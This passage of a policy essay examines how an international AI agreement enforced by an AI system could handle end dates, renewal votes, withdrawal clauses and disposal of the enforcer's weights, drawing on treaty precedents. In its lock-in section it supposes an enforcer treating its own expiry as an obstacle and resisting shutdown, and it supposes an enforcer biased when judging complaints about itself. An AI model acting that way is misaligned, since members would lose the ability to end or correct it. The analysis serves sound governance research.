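Peacock and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They recorded the notice period in 619 multilateral environmental treaties. About 36% gave none, 34% required exactly twelve months, just over a quarter required less, and around 2% required more. They then modeled how the network of states and the treaties they had signed grew between 2004 and 2014. The model accounts for each treaty's subject and existing popularity, each state's power, and the influence of neighbors. The table shows the coefficients of their main model converted to odds.

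| Feature of the treaty | Odds that a state signs |
|---|---|
| Notice period over 12 months | 10.7 times those for a 12-month period |
| Notice period under 12 months | 0.16 times those for a 12-month period |
| No notice period stated | 0.57 times those for a 12-month period |
| Sanctions or revocation for non-compliance | 0.15 times those without |
| One step up a scale of authority given to a treaty body | 0.58 times |
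| One step up a scale of flexibility for members who stay | 2.07 times |

States were least likely to sign treaties with short notice periods, so they don't seem to want only easy exits. Peacock and colleagues had predicted that longer notice would attract states, because a member that must wait before leaving can't suddenly take advantage of the others. But a treaty with two years' notice still lets its members leave. The closest the data come to treaties without exit are those with no stated notice period, some of which may not allow withdrawal at all. States were less likely to sign these than treaties with twelve months' notice. This suggests that states prefer a slow exit to a fast one or none.

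The tenfold figure is fragile, however. It depends on about a dozen treaties, and when the researchers ran the model on the years 1994 to 2004, long notice periods were associated with fewer signatures. They concluded that the effect had changed over time, but with so few treaties, chance or some other feature of those treaties could also explain the reversal.

The results on enforcement bear more directly on an AI enforcer, which would combine tough sanctions with a large transfer of authority. States were much less likely to sign treaties with either feature. However, Peacock and colleagues included these features only as background controls, and other research disagrees about enforcement. In a 2013 study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, Thomas Bernauer and co-authors found that specific obligations reduced participation but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not.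 Financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it. The studies may disagree because "enforcement" in an environmental treaty can mean very mild measures. If Bernauer's team is right, an exact cap on computing power might deter states more than the system that polices it, and guaranteed access to chips might persuade some of them to join anyway.

Trade offers better evidence that flexibility helps, although this flexibility falls short of exit. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt studied anti-dumping rules, which let World Trade Organization (WTO) members put extra duties on goods that foreign companies sell below their normal price. A government can use these rules only if it has a domestic system for doing so. Kucik and Reinhardt found that governments with such a system were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged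 lower tariffs in practice. Their analysis also accounted for the possibility that governments set up these systems because they were joining. An AI agreement could similarly let a member temporarily exceed a limit under stated conditions. That might reassure some governments that would otherwise insist on a right to leave, but a temporary exemption from a training cap could last long enough for a breakout.

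### Voting rules and the smaller states

International organizations that decide unanimously are less likely than others to have an exit clause. Among the 264 that Daßler and colleagues examined, 41% of those that decide unanimously have one, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority and 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. After controlling for subject, size and differences in power, they estimate the chance of an exit clause at about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% otherwise. They don't claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both at the same time.

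Their explanation is a model with two groups, a core that can win votes and a weak group that can't. Once the organization exists, the core can change its policies at the weak group's expense. Weak states will join if they have either a veto or a free right to leave, because each limits how far the core can go. If they have neither, they will join only if breaking away unlawfully would leave them no worse off, because the core then has to treat them well enough to keep them.

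An enforcer that could stop states from leaving would eliminate that last situation. Leaving would be so difficult that weak states could no longer threaten it, and the model implies that they would then refuse to join without a veto or an exit right. So a permanent AI agreement might still attract smaller states if each could veto changes to the limits and to the enforcer's instructions. But the model leaves out shocks such as the enforcer malfunctioning or a non-party pulling ahead. A veto would not help a member in those cases, and it would let any single member block a repair.

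### Why the comparisons can mislead

Drafters choose exit clauses with particular states in mind, so comparing membership across treaties can hide a clause's effect or even make it appear reversed. Suppose 40 states are eager to sign one treaty, so its drafters leave out an exit clause and all 40 join. Only 20 states are eager to sign a second treaty, and another 10 will join only if they can leave, so its drafters include an exit clause and 30 join. The treaty with the clause has fewer members, even though the clause brought in 10 of them.

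The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Drafters who want every country to join may copy a standard exit clause from a United Nations handbook. Exit clauses would then correlate with large memberships that they did little to create.

Peacock and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by separately analyzing states that joined a treaty after it had entered into force, most of which would have had little say over its wording. The results held up, but the researchers advise caution because this analysis had to leave out network effects. No reanalysis can include negotiations that collapsed because one side insisted on permanence. These left no treaty text to code, so all of these samples are missing the cases in which permanence deterred states most.

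### States that joined without an exit clause

The United Nations Charter has no exit clause, and the UN has 193 member states. The omission was partly a reaction to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Helfer notes that Germany, Italy, Japan and several others used their right to leave the League before the Second World War and so escaped even its mild sanctions.

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, delegates put on record that the UN did not aim to compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances drove it to withdraw. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving, and nobody stopped it. It returned in 1966 and accepted the UN's description of its absence as a pause in cooperation.

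Several Soviet-bloc states left UN bodies in the 1950s and later returned. Some scholars take these returns as proof that international law forbids leaving such bodies. Helfer suggests they may instead show that barring withdrawal is a poor way to promote cooperation. After Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the United States persuaded the other members to add an exit clause to the agency's constitution.

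The WHO's constitution doesn't mention withdrawal, so when the United States joined in 1948, Congress approved membership on condition that the country could leave on a year's notice. The United States relied on that condition when it left in January 2026. This is a single case, but it suggests that a superpower might respond to a permanent AI agreement by attaching its own exit right and joining only if the other parties accept it.

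The European treaties are a stronger counter-example because they involved courts, majority votes and binding law. Six states founded the European Economic Community in 1957 for an unlimited period, and 21 more had joined by 2007, before any exit clause took effect. Members still behaved as if they could leave. Britain held a referendum on its membership in 1975, two years after joining, and both campaigns assumed that Britain would leave if voters chose to.

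According to Peacock and colleagues, some states preparing to join the European Union in 2004 campaigned for an exit clause, with support from Britain and Denmark, as protection against policies they might come to dislike. The lack of a clause in force did not stop them from joining, although drafters had already included one in the proposed European constitution.

None of these bodies or the treaties in the statistical samples could physically stop a member from leaving. If an agreement's enforcer could, governments would probably be more reluctant to join than the treaty data suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

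Federations come closer to AI-enforced agreements, because a federal government has an army. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court held that Texas had remained a state throughout the Civil War and that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the others. Americans had not agreed on whether states could leave when the union formed. When Virginia and New York ratified the Constitution in 1788, they declared that the people could take back the powers they were granting.

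All six Australian colonies joined a federation described as "indissoluble" in the 1900 act that created it. When about two-thirds of Western Australia's voters chose to secede in 1933, the British Parliament declined to act on their petition, and the state stayed. The colonies' decision to join is good evidence that governments will sometimes knowingly accept a permanent union. But the colonies already shared a monarch, a language and the protection of the British navy, and none feared that another would soon become powerful enough to dominate it.

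Treaties that expressly forbid one side from leaving are uncommon. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty under which the United States leases its naval base at Guantanamo Bay from Cuba. The lease continues until both governments agree to change or end it, unless the United States abandons the base. Cuba's government has long called the arrangement illegitimate, but American forces are still there. A smaller state might see itself in Cuba's position if it joined a permanent AI agreement whose enforcer answered mainly to the strongest members.

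## Choosing when the agreement and the enforcer's powers expire

A small state that fears being trapped might accept an agreement that ends on a known date. All members would be released at once, so no government would have to leave first. Drafters can set no end date, a fixed end date, or a term that members may renew by vote, or they can keep the limits until specified conditions are met and then loosen them. All four designs work while governments agree. They differ mainly in what happens during a deadlock, and if the enforcer is an AI, someone has to program that outcome in advance.

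### No end date

An agreement without an end date stays in force during a deadlock. Loosening it takes a decision, so a government that likes the existing limits can keep them by refusing to change them.

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement proposes a ban that would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer a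 halt that leaders can end early to one that leaders must keep extending. Amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block any loosening.

A deadlocked agreement would grow weaker every year, however, unless it included measures to offset improvements in algorithms. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Over five years that is a factor of 243, so a cap of 10²⁴ operations would by then allow a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. For this reason Scher and colleagues also restrict research on algorithms and let a technical body adjust definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the change.

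### A fixed term and the end of New START

New START had a ten-year term from February 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but Donald Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump wrote that he would rather have experts work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, implied that another extension would not have been legal, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

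Both governments publicly said they wanted some arrangement. Washington wanted it to include China, which had far fewer warheads and refused to negotiate. Because the agreement had a plain fixed term, that disagreement was enough to end every limit.

Informal restraint has been a poor substitute for New START. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen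 in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which falls far short of a cap on warheads.

Under the treaty, the two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, NPR reports, although Russia stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023. An AI enforcer would probably keep monitoring until the agreement expired, so a single expiry date would end the limits and the monitoring together. Drafters could instead let the limits end first and keep the monitoring for another year or two. Each government could then see whether the others were racing before deciding whether to race itself.

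### A renewal vote and the 1995 extension

At a 1995 conference in New York, the NPT's parties had to decide by majority how long the treaty would last. They could not choose to end it immediately, so states that disliked the treaty could at most push for a short final term.

The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Some states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed terms, because each renewal would give them another chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. As a package, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The extension decision recorded that a majority supported indefinite extension, which avoided a vote that would have exposed the split.

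The reluctant states could use this leverage only once. Thirty years later, the Middle East still has no such zone, and a dispute over it is one reason the treaty's 2015 review conference failed, but the extension remains in force. If drafters of an AI agreement want members to keep reviewing it, they should not offer an indefinite extension as an option, because choosing it would end all later votes on extension.

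They also need a rule for what happens if a renewal vote fails, which the NPT lacked. If a failed vote ends the agreement, a government that wants it gone only has to block renewal. If the agreement continues after a failed vote, it effectively has no end date, and the parties just meet regularly.

### When expiry met snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal combined an expiry date with a deadlock rule that favored penalties. Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Under its snapback procedure, the suspended sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue the relief. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a participant started a thirty-day countdown by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance".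 Any of the five permanent members can normally veto a penalty, but under this procedure a veto could only block continued relief, so a deadlock brought the sanctions back.

The resolution was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect, and the snapback power would expire with it. Governments that held this power had to start the process by mid-September or lose it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so on 28 August, according to La Nueva Radio YA's *18 de octubre de 2025*, an opinion piece that argues Iran's case. The Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the expiry date.

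Russia and China deny that the snapback was lawful. Russia's representative told the Council that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans had forfeited the procedure by their own violations. This argument has some legal support, since the International Court of Justice held in a 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them. But the Europeans had never left the deal, and the procedure required only a notice from a participant.

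The conflict between the dates is easier to resolve than the dispute over who could give notice. Paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. So if the notice of 28 August was valid, the sanctions are in force and the resolution never expired, but if it was invalid, the resolution ended on schedule and the Council has no further mandate on the matter. *Russia, China Reject UN Security Council Meeting on Iran* (2026), from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, reports that Russia and China argued the latter in July 2026.

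Snapback removed the veto over penalties, but governments then disagreed about whether the notice was valid, and they have left that question unsettled for more than a year. An AI enforcer with a snapback rule would have had to decide on 27 September and act on its decision. Drafters who copy the rule should state who may give notice, whether a state that is itself in breach may do so, and who settles a challenge within the thirty days.

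The expiry date also pressured the Europeans to use the power while they had it. A simple fix would be to let any complaint filed before the expiry date continue to completion afterward.

### Limits that loosen when conditions are met

A fixed expiry date may not match how dangerous AI is when that date arrives. An agreement can instead set relaxation conditions, which loosen the limits once members have met them. Finke grades seven approaches on accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the risk has fallen), verifiability (how easily everyone can agree that members have met it), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves governments) and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before).

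| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
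| Conditions that members specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness here covers everything that reduces the risks of AI, from safety research to government plans for mass unemployment.

Finke thinks that governments would probably care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, then precedent. He doesn't add up the grades, but doing so shows that this order can change which option comes first. If high counts for 3, medium for 2 and low for 1, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points when all four qualities count equally. When the qualities have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the fixed time limit gets 19.

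Preparedness is also the hardest condition to write down. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a challenge open to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early. AI companies would also have a financial reason to meet the wording of any condition without achieving its purpose.

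The easier conditions have their own weaknesses. If the limits expire after a few years without AI incidents, anyone who wants to keep them could cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap are also weak evidence of what would happen without one. If the condition is a global AI project that must include a particular state, that state can keep the agreement in force by staying out.

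Under any of these conditions, a deadlock would be over whether members have met the condition, and the limits would stay until someone certified that they had. Software could count incidents, but certifying preparedness would mean judging whether advanced AI is safe. An AI enforcer would be a poor judge of this, since the answer might decide whether it kept its powers.

Finke's proposal would postpone the problem by applying AI limits for five years while a new organization drafted conditions on rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Members could also withdraw earlier on four months' notice. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on limits. Unlike the convention, his proposal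 would impose limits from the start.

He doesn't say what happens if members deadlock over whether to extend or terminate the agreement. Since he says it should end after five years, it would presumably lapse. The government least worried about AI would then have the strongest position, because it could reject every draft and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that approval by a designated group of members could be enough, but the members would first have to agree on who was in the group.

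Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their tentative list of conditions includes expert consensus, strong controls on misuse, a cautious global AI project, and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Critics of the MIRI draft say this is not an exit plan. Many want a controlled takeoff instead, in which governments would let AI grow more capable under supervision and use the stronger systems for safety research. They argue that a ban on AI research would slow the work that is supposed to end the halt. They also doubt that a halt could last for decades, and one says that similar regimes often broke down in war games.

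Defenders reply that the draft creates a body with the power to change the rules. It could approve new development once someone produced a credible safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. The defenders think more detail now would be guesswork. The critics answer that once that body started approving development, the plan would be much the same as theirs.

The draft does have a procedure for ending the halt, as its defenders say, but the procedure works only if the United States and China agree. The draft sets no firm criterion that either could hold the other to. If China accepted a safety case and the United States did not, the halt would continue, and China would have to wait or withdraw.

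### Cheating before the end date

A known end date also affects what governments do before it arrives. Suppose two states agree to a cap for a single five-year term, and cooperation is worth 1 a year to each. A state that cheats gains 3 once, and cooperation then ends for good. With four years left, a cheater gives up 4 to gain 3, so complying is better, but with two years left it gives up only 2. Complying is better only while more than three years remain, which is the first two years of the term.

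Even that assumes each state trusts the other to comply to the end. If both expect cheating once three years remain, the agreement is worth only the two years before that point. That is less than the gain from cheating, so each state would do better to cheat on the first day. People in laboratory versions of this game usually cooperate until near the end, and governments might too, but drafters shouldn't depend on it.

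Renewal can solve the problem. Suppose the states renew each five-year term with probability *r*. They have the least to lose just before a renewal decision. At that point the chance of one more term is *r*, the chance of a second is *r*², and so on. The expected number of future years is

5*r* + 5*r*² + 5*r*³ + … = 5*r*/(1 − *r*)

Complying is the better choice if this is more than 3, which holds whenever *r* is above 37.5%. States have even more to lose earlier in the term, so they have no incentive to cheat at any point.

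The required probability depends on the length of the terms and the size of the gain. A gain of 30 may be closer to what a government would expect from breakout.

| Length of each term | Renewal chance needed if cheating gains 3 | If cheating gains 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 97% |
| 2 years | 60% | 94% |
| 5 years | 37.5% | 86% |
| 10 years | 23% | 75% |

Short terms therefore work only if members are confident of renewal. A single two-year extension, like the one Finke proposes, would be too short to remove the temptation in the example if nothing followed it, even if the extension were certain. Each state also acts on its own estimate of the chance of renewal, so the agreement is only as secure as the more pessimistic state's estimate makes it.

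Members could also decide earlier. If they voted every year on adding a year to a five-year term, the vote would always come with four years left. In the example, if they voted no, they would have a year to negotiate before cheating became worthwhile.

### What fast detection changes

An AI enforcer could reduce the gain from cheating. Suppose cheating brings in 6 a year until the others notice, which takes six months, so the gain is 3. An enforcer that noticed within two weeks would cut the gain to about 0.23, and complying would be better than cheating until twelve weeks before the end date. If the enforcer could also stop the forbidden training run by withholding chip permits, the gain would fall to nearly zero, and even an agreement with a single fixed term could hold until its last day.

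Detecting breaches doesn't prevent lawful preparation. A cap on training runs doesn't stop a state from buying chips, hiring engineers, or writing the code for a run to start as soon as the cap ends. None of this breaches the agreement, so the enforcer has no reason to act. Finke warns that if AI developers are confident an agreement will lapse, they will use the remaining time to prepare. By his figures, the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take twelve. A state that waited until expiry to build could start up to a year behind a rival that had built in advance, so a cautious government would build in advance too.

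New START had the same gap. It limited deployed warheads, but both sides could still load many more quickly, as an analyst notes in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Experts told Reuters that within a couple of years each side could deploy hundreds more than the treaty had allowed.

An enforcer could at least count everyone's chips and publish the totals. That would prevent surprises, but proof that a rival was stockpiling might also start the race early. Drafters could limit the stockpiles. The MIRI draft would move any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, into monitored facilities. Chip production would continue, though, so stockpiles would still grow. Drafters could also phase out the cap. If the cap doubled every six months after the term ended, it would reach sixteen times its original level in two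 years, so a large stockpile would give its owner an advantage only gradually.

### Powers that lapse and powers that last

Members can set the enforcer's powers to end on a different date from the agreement's limits. They can make a power lapse unless they renew it, or let it last until they revoke it.

Suppose five states each hold a share of a cryptographic key, and any three shares are enough to use it. In one design, the enforcer loses its powers unless the members use the key every three months. In another, the members need the key only to switch the enforcer off. Two governments want to keep the enforcer, two want to stop it, and the fifth is holding an election and does nothing. Neither side has three shares, so the enforcer stops under the first design and continues under the second.

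The UN has used both rules in the same sanctions regimes. Sanctions on Iran last until the Council ends them, but the expert panel that monitors them needs a fresh mandate. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China ended the monitoring (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026) by vetoing an extension that eleven members supported (Siasat, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The Council had authorized the panel a year earlier but never approved its members. A Russian veto also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. In both cases the sanctions remained, but UN experts no longer had a mandate to monitor them.

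A mandate that continues until revoked can outlast its purpose. The UN's weapons inspectors for Iraq left the country in March 2003, just before the American invasion, but the Security Council didn't end their mandate until June 2007.

These cases suggest different rules for different powers. Monitoring should generally last until members revoke it, because a gap leaves every government guessing whether the others are complying. The power to punish should lapse unless members renew it, because a faulty enforcer could do great harm while they argued about revoking it. A state planning a breakout could block the renewal first, so members would need time to respond between a failed vote and the date the power expires.

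Chip permits complicate this, because an expired permit restricts the chip's owner. When the enforcer's power to issue permits lapses, every chip in the coalition stops, so a government could shut down its rivals' data centers by blocking a renewal vote. If chips instead ran freely when permits stopped arriving, a state could escape the limits by jamming the signal.

As a middle option, chips without a current permit could still run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables effectively prevent it while still letting chips run existing models. The members could also create a permanent permit at the start and split it among themselves, so that four of the five could release all the chips if the enforcer failed. They would have to guard it well, since anyone who assembled enough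 of the pieces could remove the limits.

### Who gets the weights, data and hardware

After the enforcer's powers end, the members still have to dispose of the system, and its weights are the hardest part. A state that kept a copy would have a capable AI and could study it to learn what kinds of cheating the enforcer missed, which would help the state evade a successor.

Deleting the weights is safer, but only if the members know where every copy is. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government could make an AI system enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would store copies of the weights in several places and reload the original to check whether later versions' goals had changed. Engineers might want the same precautions for a temporary enforcer, to guard against accidents and tampering, but each copy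 makes complete deletion harder to prove. The members could encrypt every stored copy from the beginning and split the key among themselves. Destroying enough shares of the key would then make all the copies useless, except any stolen from a running machine.

The enforcer would also hold sensitive records, perhaps including details of military data centers. When the Security Council closed its inspection body for Iraq in 2007, it asked the Secretary-General to keep sensitive weapons information under strict control. Since some of the enforcer's records would have come from rival intelligence services, members of an AI agreement could return records to the states that supplied them and seal the rest. If the enforcer had learned from these records, its weights might still contain some of the information, which is another reason to delete the weights.

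When the agreement expires, each state could take over the sensors on its territory. The enforcer's computers are a greater concern, because a large cluster of AI chips with no limits on its use would be ideal for breakout. The state hosting it could seize it on the last day. Drafters could spread the cluster across several countries, or require the members to dismantle it while the limits still applied.

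### How a temporary enforcer could become permanent

An end date does not guarantee that the enforcer will stop operating. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would support such an institution.

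Their account of how it might start is more relevant to a five-year agreement. An institution doesn't have to be very stable at first. Its founders could invest enough to keep it secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life. Meanwhile, they could wait for better technology and put off deciding what to make permanent. Some of the main costs come early, and Finnveden and colleagues give the central enforcement of international agreements as an example. Once governments have paid for that, making the arrangement last much longer might be cheap.

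Forethought's essay calls the self-reinforcing version of this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might be secure for only ten years at first, but they could use that time to extend their rule by another twenty, and then another forty.

An AI enforcer could follow a similar path without anyone planning it. During the first term, governments might retire their own inspectors and let their military and economic systems come to rely on the enforcer. At the renewal vote, most of the evidence about rivals would come from the enforcer's reports. Because replacing it would be slow and frightening, members might take the easier option of renewing it for a longer term, and be even less able to manage without it when that term ended.

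A high chance of renewal also removed the temptation to cheat in the earlier example. If each renewal has a 50% chance, an enforcer has about a 0.1% chance of being renewed ten times in a row. That rises to 35% if each renewal has a 90% chance, and to 90% if each has a 99% chance. An agreement stable enough to discourage cheating for large gains would therefore be fairly likely to last a very long time.

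New START gives some reason to doubt that renewal would become automatic, since the United States and Russia let it expire after fifteen years. But neither country's economy depended on the treaty, and it had no power to stop either government from doing anything. The argument that renewal would become automatic is strongest for an enforcer that controls chips or weapons and weak for one that only monitors.

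MacAskill also sees a benefit in the same process. His later post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month and then decide, with better information, whether to continue. He thinks a one-month pause would be much easier to achieve than one lasting decades, and that it could grow into a long one if needed. One reader replied that opponents would expect the short pause to lead to an indefinite one. Another pointed out that his similar proposal for temporary, renegotiable constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in. Monthly terms would also do little to discourage cheating. In the earlier example, they would deter it only if the chance of renewal were above 97%.

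Drafters could make the enforcer's goal itself temporary. The institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep going until something outside stopped them or their own values implied that they should stop. An enforcer with the goal of preventing superintelligence might treat its own expiry as an obstacle to that goal. One with the goal of enforcing a particular agreement only while it is in force would not have that reason to resist expiring. This approach requires engineers to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody knows how to do yet.

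Other safeguards rely less on the enforcer's goals. Drafters could forbid renewals longer than the previous term and require members to collect some of their own evidence before each vote. They could also require a larger majority for each successive renewal, but this would make renewal less likely and so bring back the temptation to cheat.

The members could also rehearse a shutdown by switching the enforcer off for a week every year. If they couldn't cope without it, they would learn well before the vote that the arrangement was no longer temporary. A state could use the week to start a forbidden training run, but a run that needed months would still be going when the enforcer was switched back on.

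## Writing the grounds, notice and proof for withdrawal

A withdrawal clause lets one state leave an agreement before the end date that releases all members. Its drafters have to decide which reasons for leaving count, how long the state must wait, and whose signature proves that the state intends to leave. Diplomats have usually argued about these points after a state announced its departure, but an AI enforcer would have to act on the answers the same day.

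### Who judges the reasons

Some treaties, such as the Paris Agreement, let members withdraw without giving a reason. An enforcer applying such a clause would only confirm who sent the notice and count the days until the withdrawal takes effect.

The Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons in full but doesn't limit what those reasons may be. The other members can learn from the explanation what went wrong and try to fix it. Software could confirm that a notice includes an explanation.

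Arms-control treaties mostly follow Article X of the NPT, which lets the state judge whether extraordinary events justify its exit. The events must relate to the treaty's subject, but that is a loose test. The United States used the same formula in December 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose purpose was to limit defenses against long-range missiles. Finke quotes President Bush's public explanation that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not dispute that the United States could leave.

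A government could make the same argument about a cap on AI training, for instance by claiming that the cap stops it from building defenses against AI-run cyberattacks. An enforcer that had to decide whether this was an extraordinary event would be ruling on national strategy. Even drafters who want the strictest limits on AI leave this judgment to the state. *Article XV* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, copies the NPT's wording on extraordinary events almost exactly.

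The alternative is to have someone else review the reasons. The Security Council promised in Resolution 1887 (2009) to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, including the events that the state cites. But if its members thought the reasons were poor, the Council would have to rely on its general powers over threats to peace, and any permanent member could veto their use. The Vienna Convention goes further when a state relies on another state's breach or on a fundamental change of circumstances. Under Article 65, the state must tell the other parties its reasons and normally wait at least three months, and if any party objects, they must all seek a peaceful settlement.

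An AI agreement could give the review to a panel of governments, although the departing state's rivals would probably be on the panel. Giving it to the enforcer would be worse, because one of the most likely reasons for leaving is that the enforcer has malfunctioned, perhaps by cutting off a state's chips after a false alarm. The enforcer would then be judging a complaint about itself, and the fault that caused the false alarm might also make it reject the complaint.

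Drafters could instead list events that people can check. A state might be allowed to leave if a non-party acquires more than a stated number of advanced chips, if a party attacks a monitored data center, or if chip permits fail to arrive for thirty days. When the complaint is about the enforcer, the evidence should come from records that the enforcer can't alter. No list will cover every event, so drafters would probably also keep the self-judged ground, with a longer notice period.

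### Leaving during a war

Two treaties stop a state from leaving in wartime. Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention takes effect after six months, but if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it takes effect only when the conflict ends. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, applies the same rule after twelve months. Governments want anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons most when they are fighting, so without this rule they could leave the bans when the bans were most needed.

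Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, and all five had left by February 2026. Ukraine could not leave because, unlike them, it was at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention has no procedure for suspension, and several members objected. Nobody could make Ukraine comply, but an enforcer that controlled chip permits might have been able to.

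The same bar in an AI agreement would be far harder on a state under attack. An attacker outside the agreement could train whatever it liked and keep its victim under the cap by continuing to fight. But governments at war are more likely to rush a dangerous training run. The bar makes most sense for narrow duties that a state can keep without risking defeat, such as a ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons. Applying it to a general training cap would probably drive away states that expect to be attacked.

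An enforcer would also need to know when a war had ended. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 18 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported that on 1 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, suggested that Iran might leave the NPT if hostilities resumed. His wording implies that they had stopped. Five weeks later, The National's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026) reported that hostilities were continuing, though the two countries were trading strikes less often than in the war's first months. If the NPT barred withdrawal during a war, an enforcer would have to choose between these accounts.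 Drafters could have the parties vote on whether the war had ended, with a rule for a tie.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them, started work there in 1992 and found inconsistencies in the country's account of its plutonium. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the agency of bias.

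The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks with it in New York. On 11 June, with one day left, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

North Korea's suspension of its withdrawal lasted almost ten years. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium program, but the deal collapsed in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect immediately. Finke notes that it cited hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. It told the Security Council that it needed to give only one more day's notice because the rest of the notice period had run in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon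 in October 2006.

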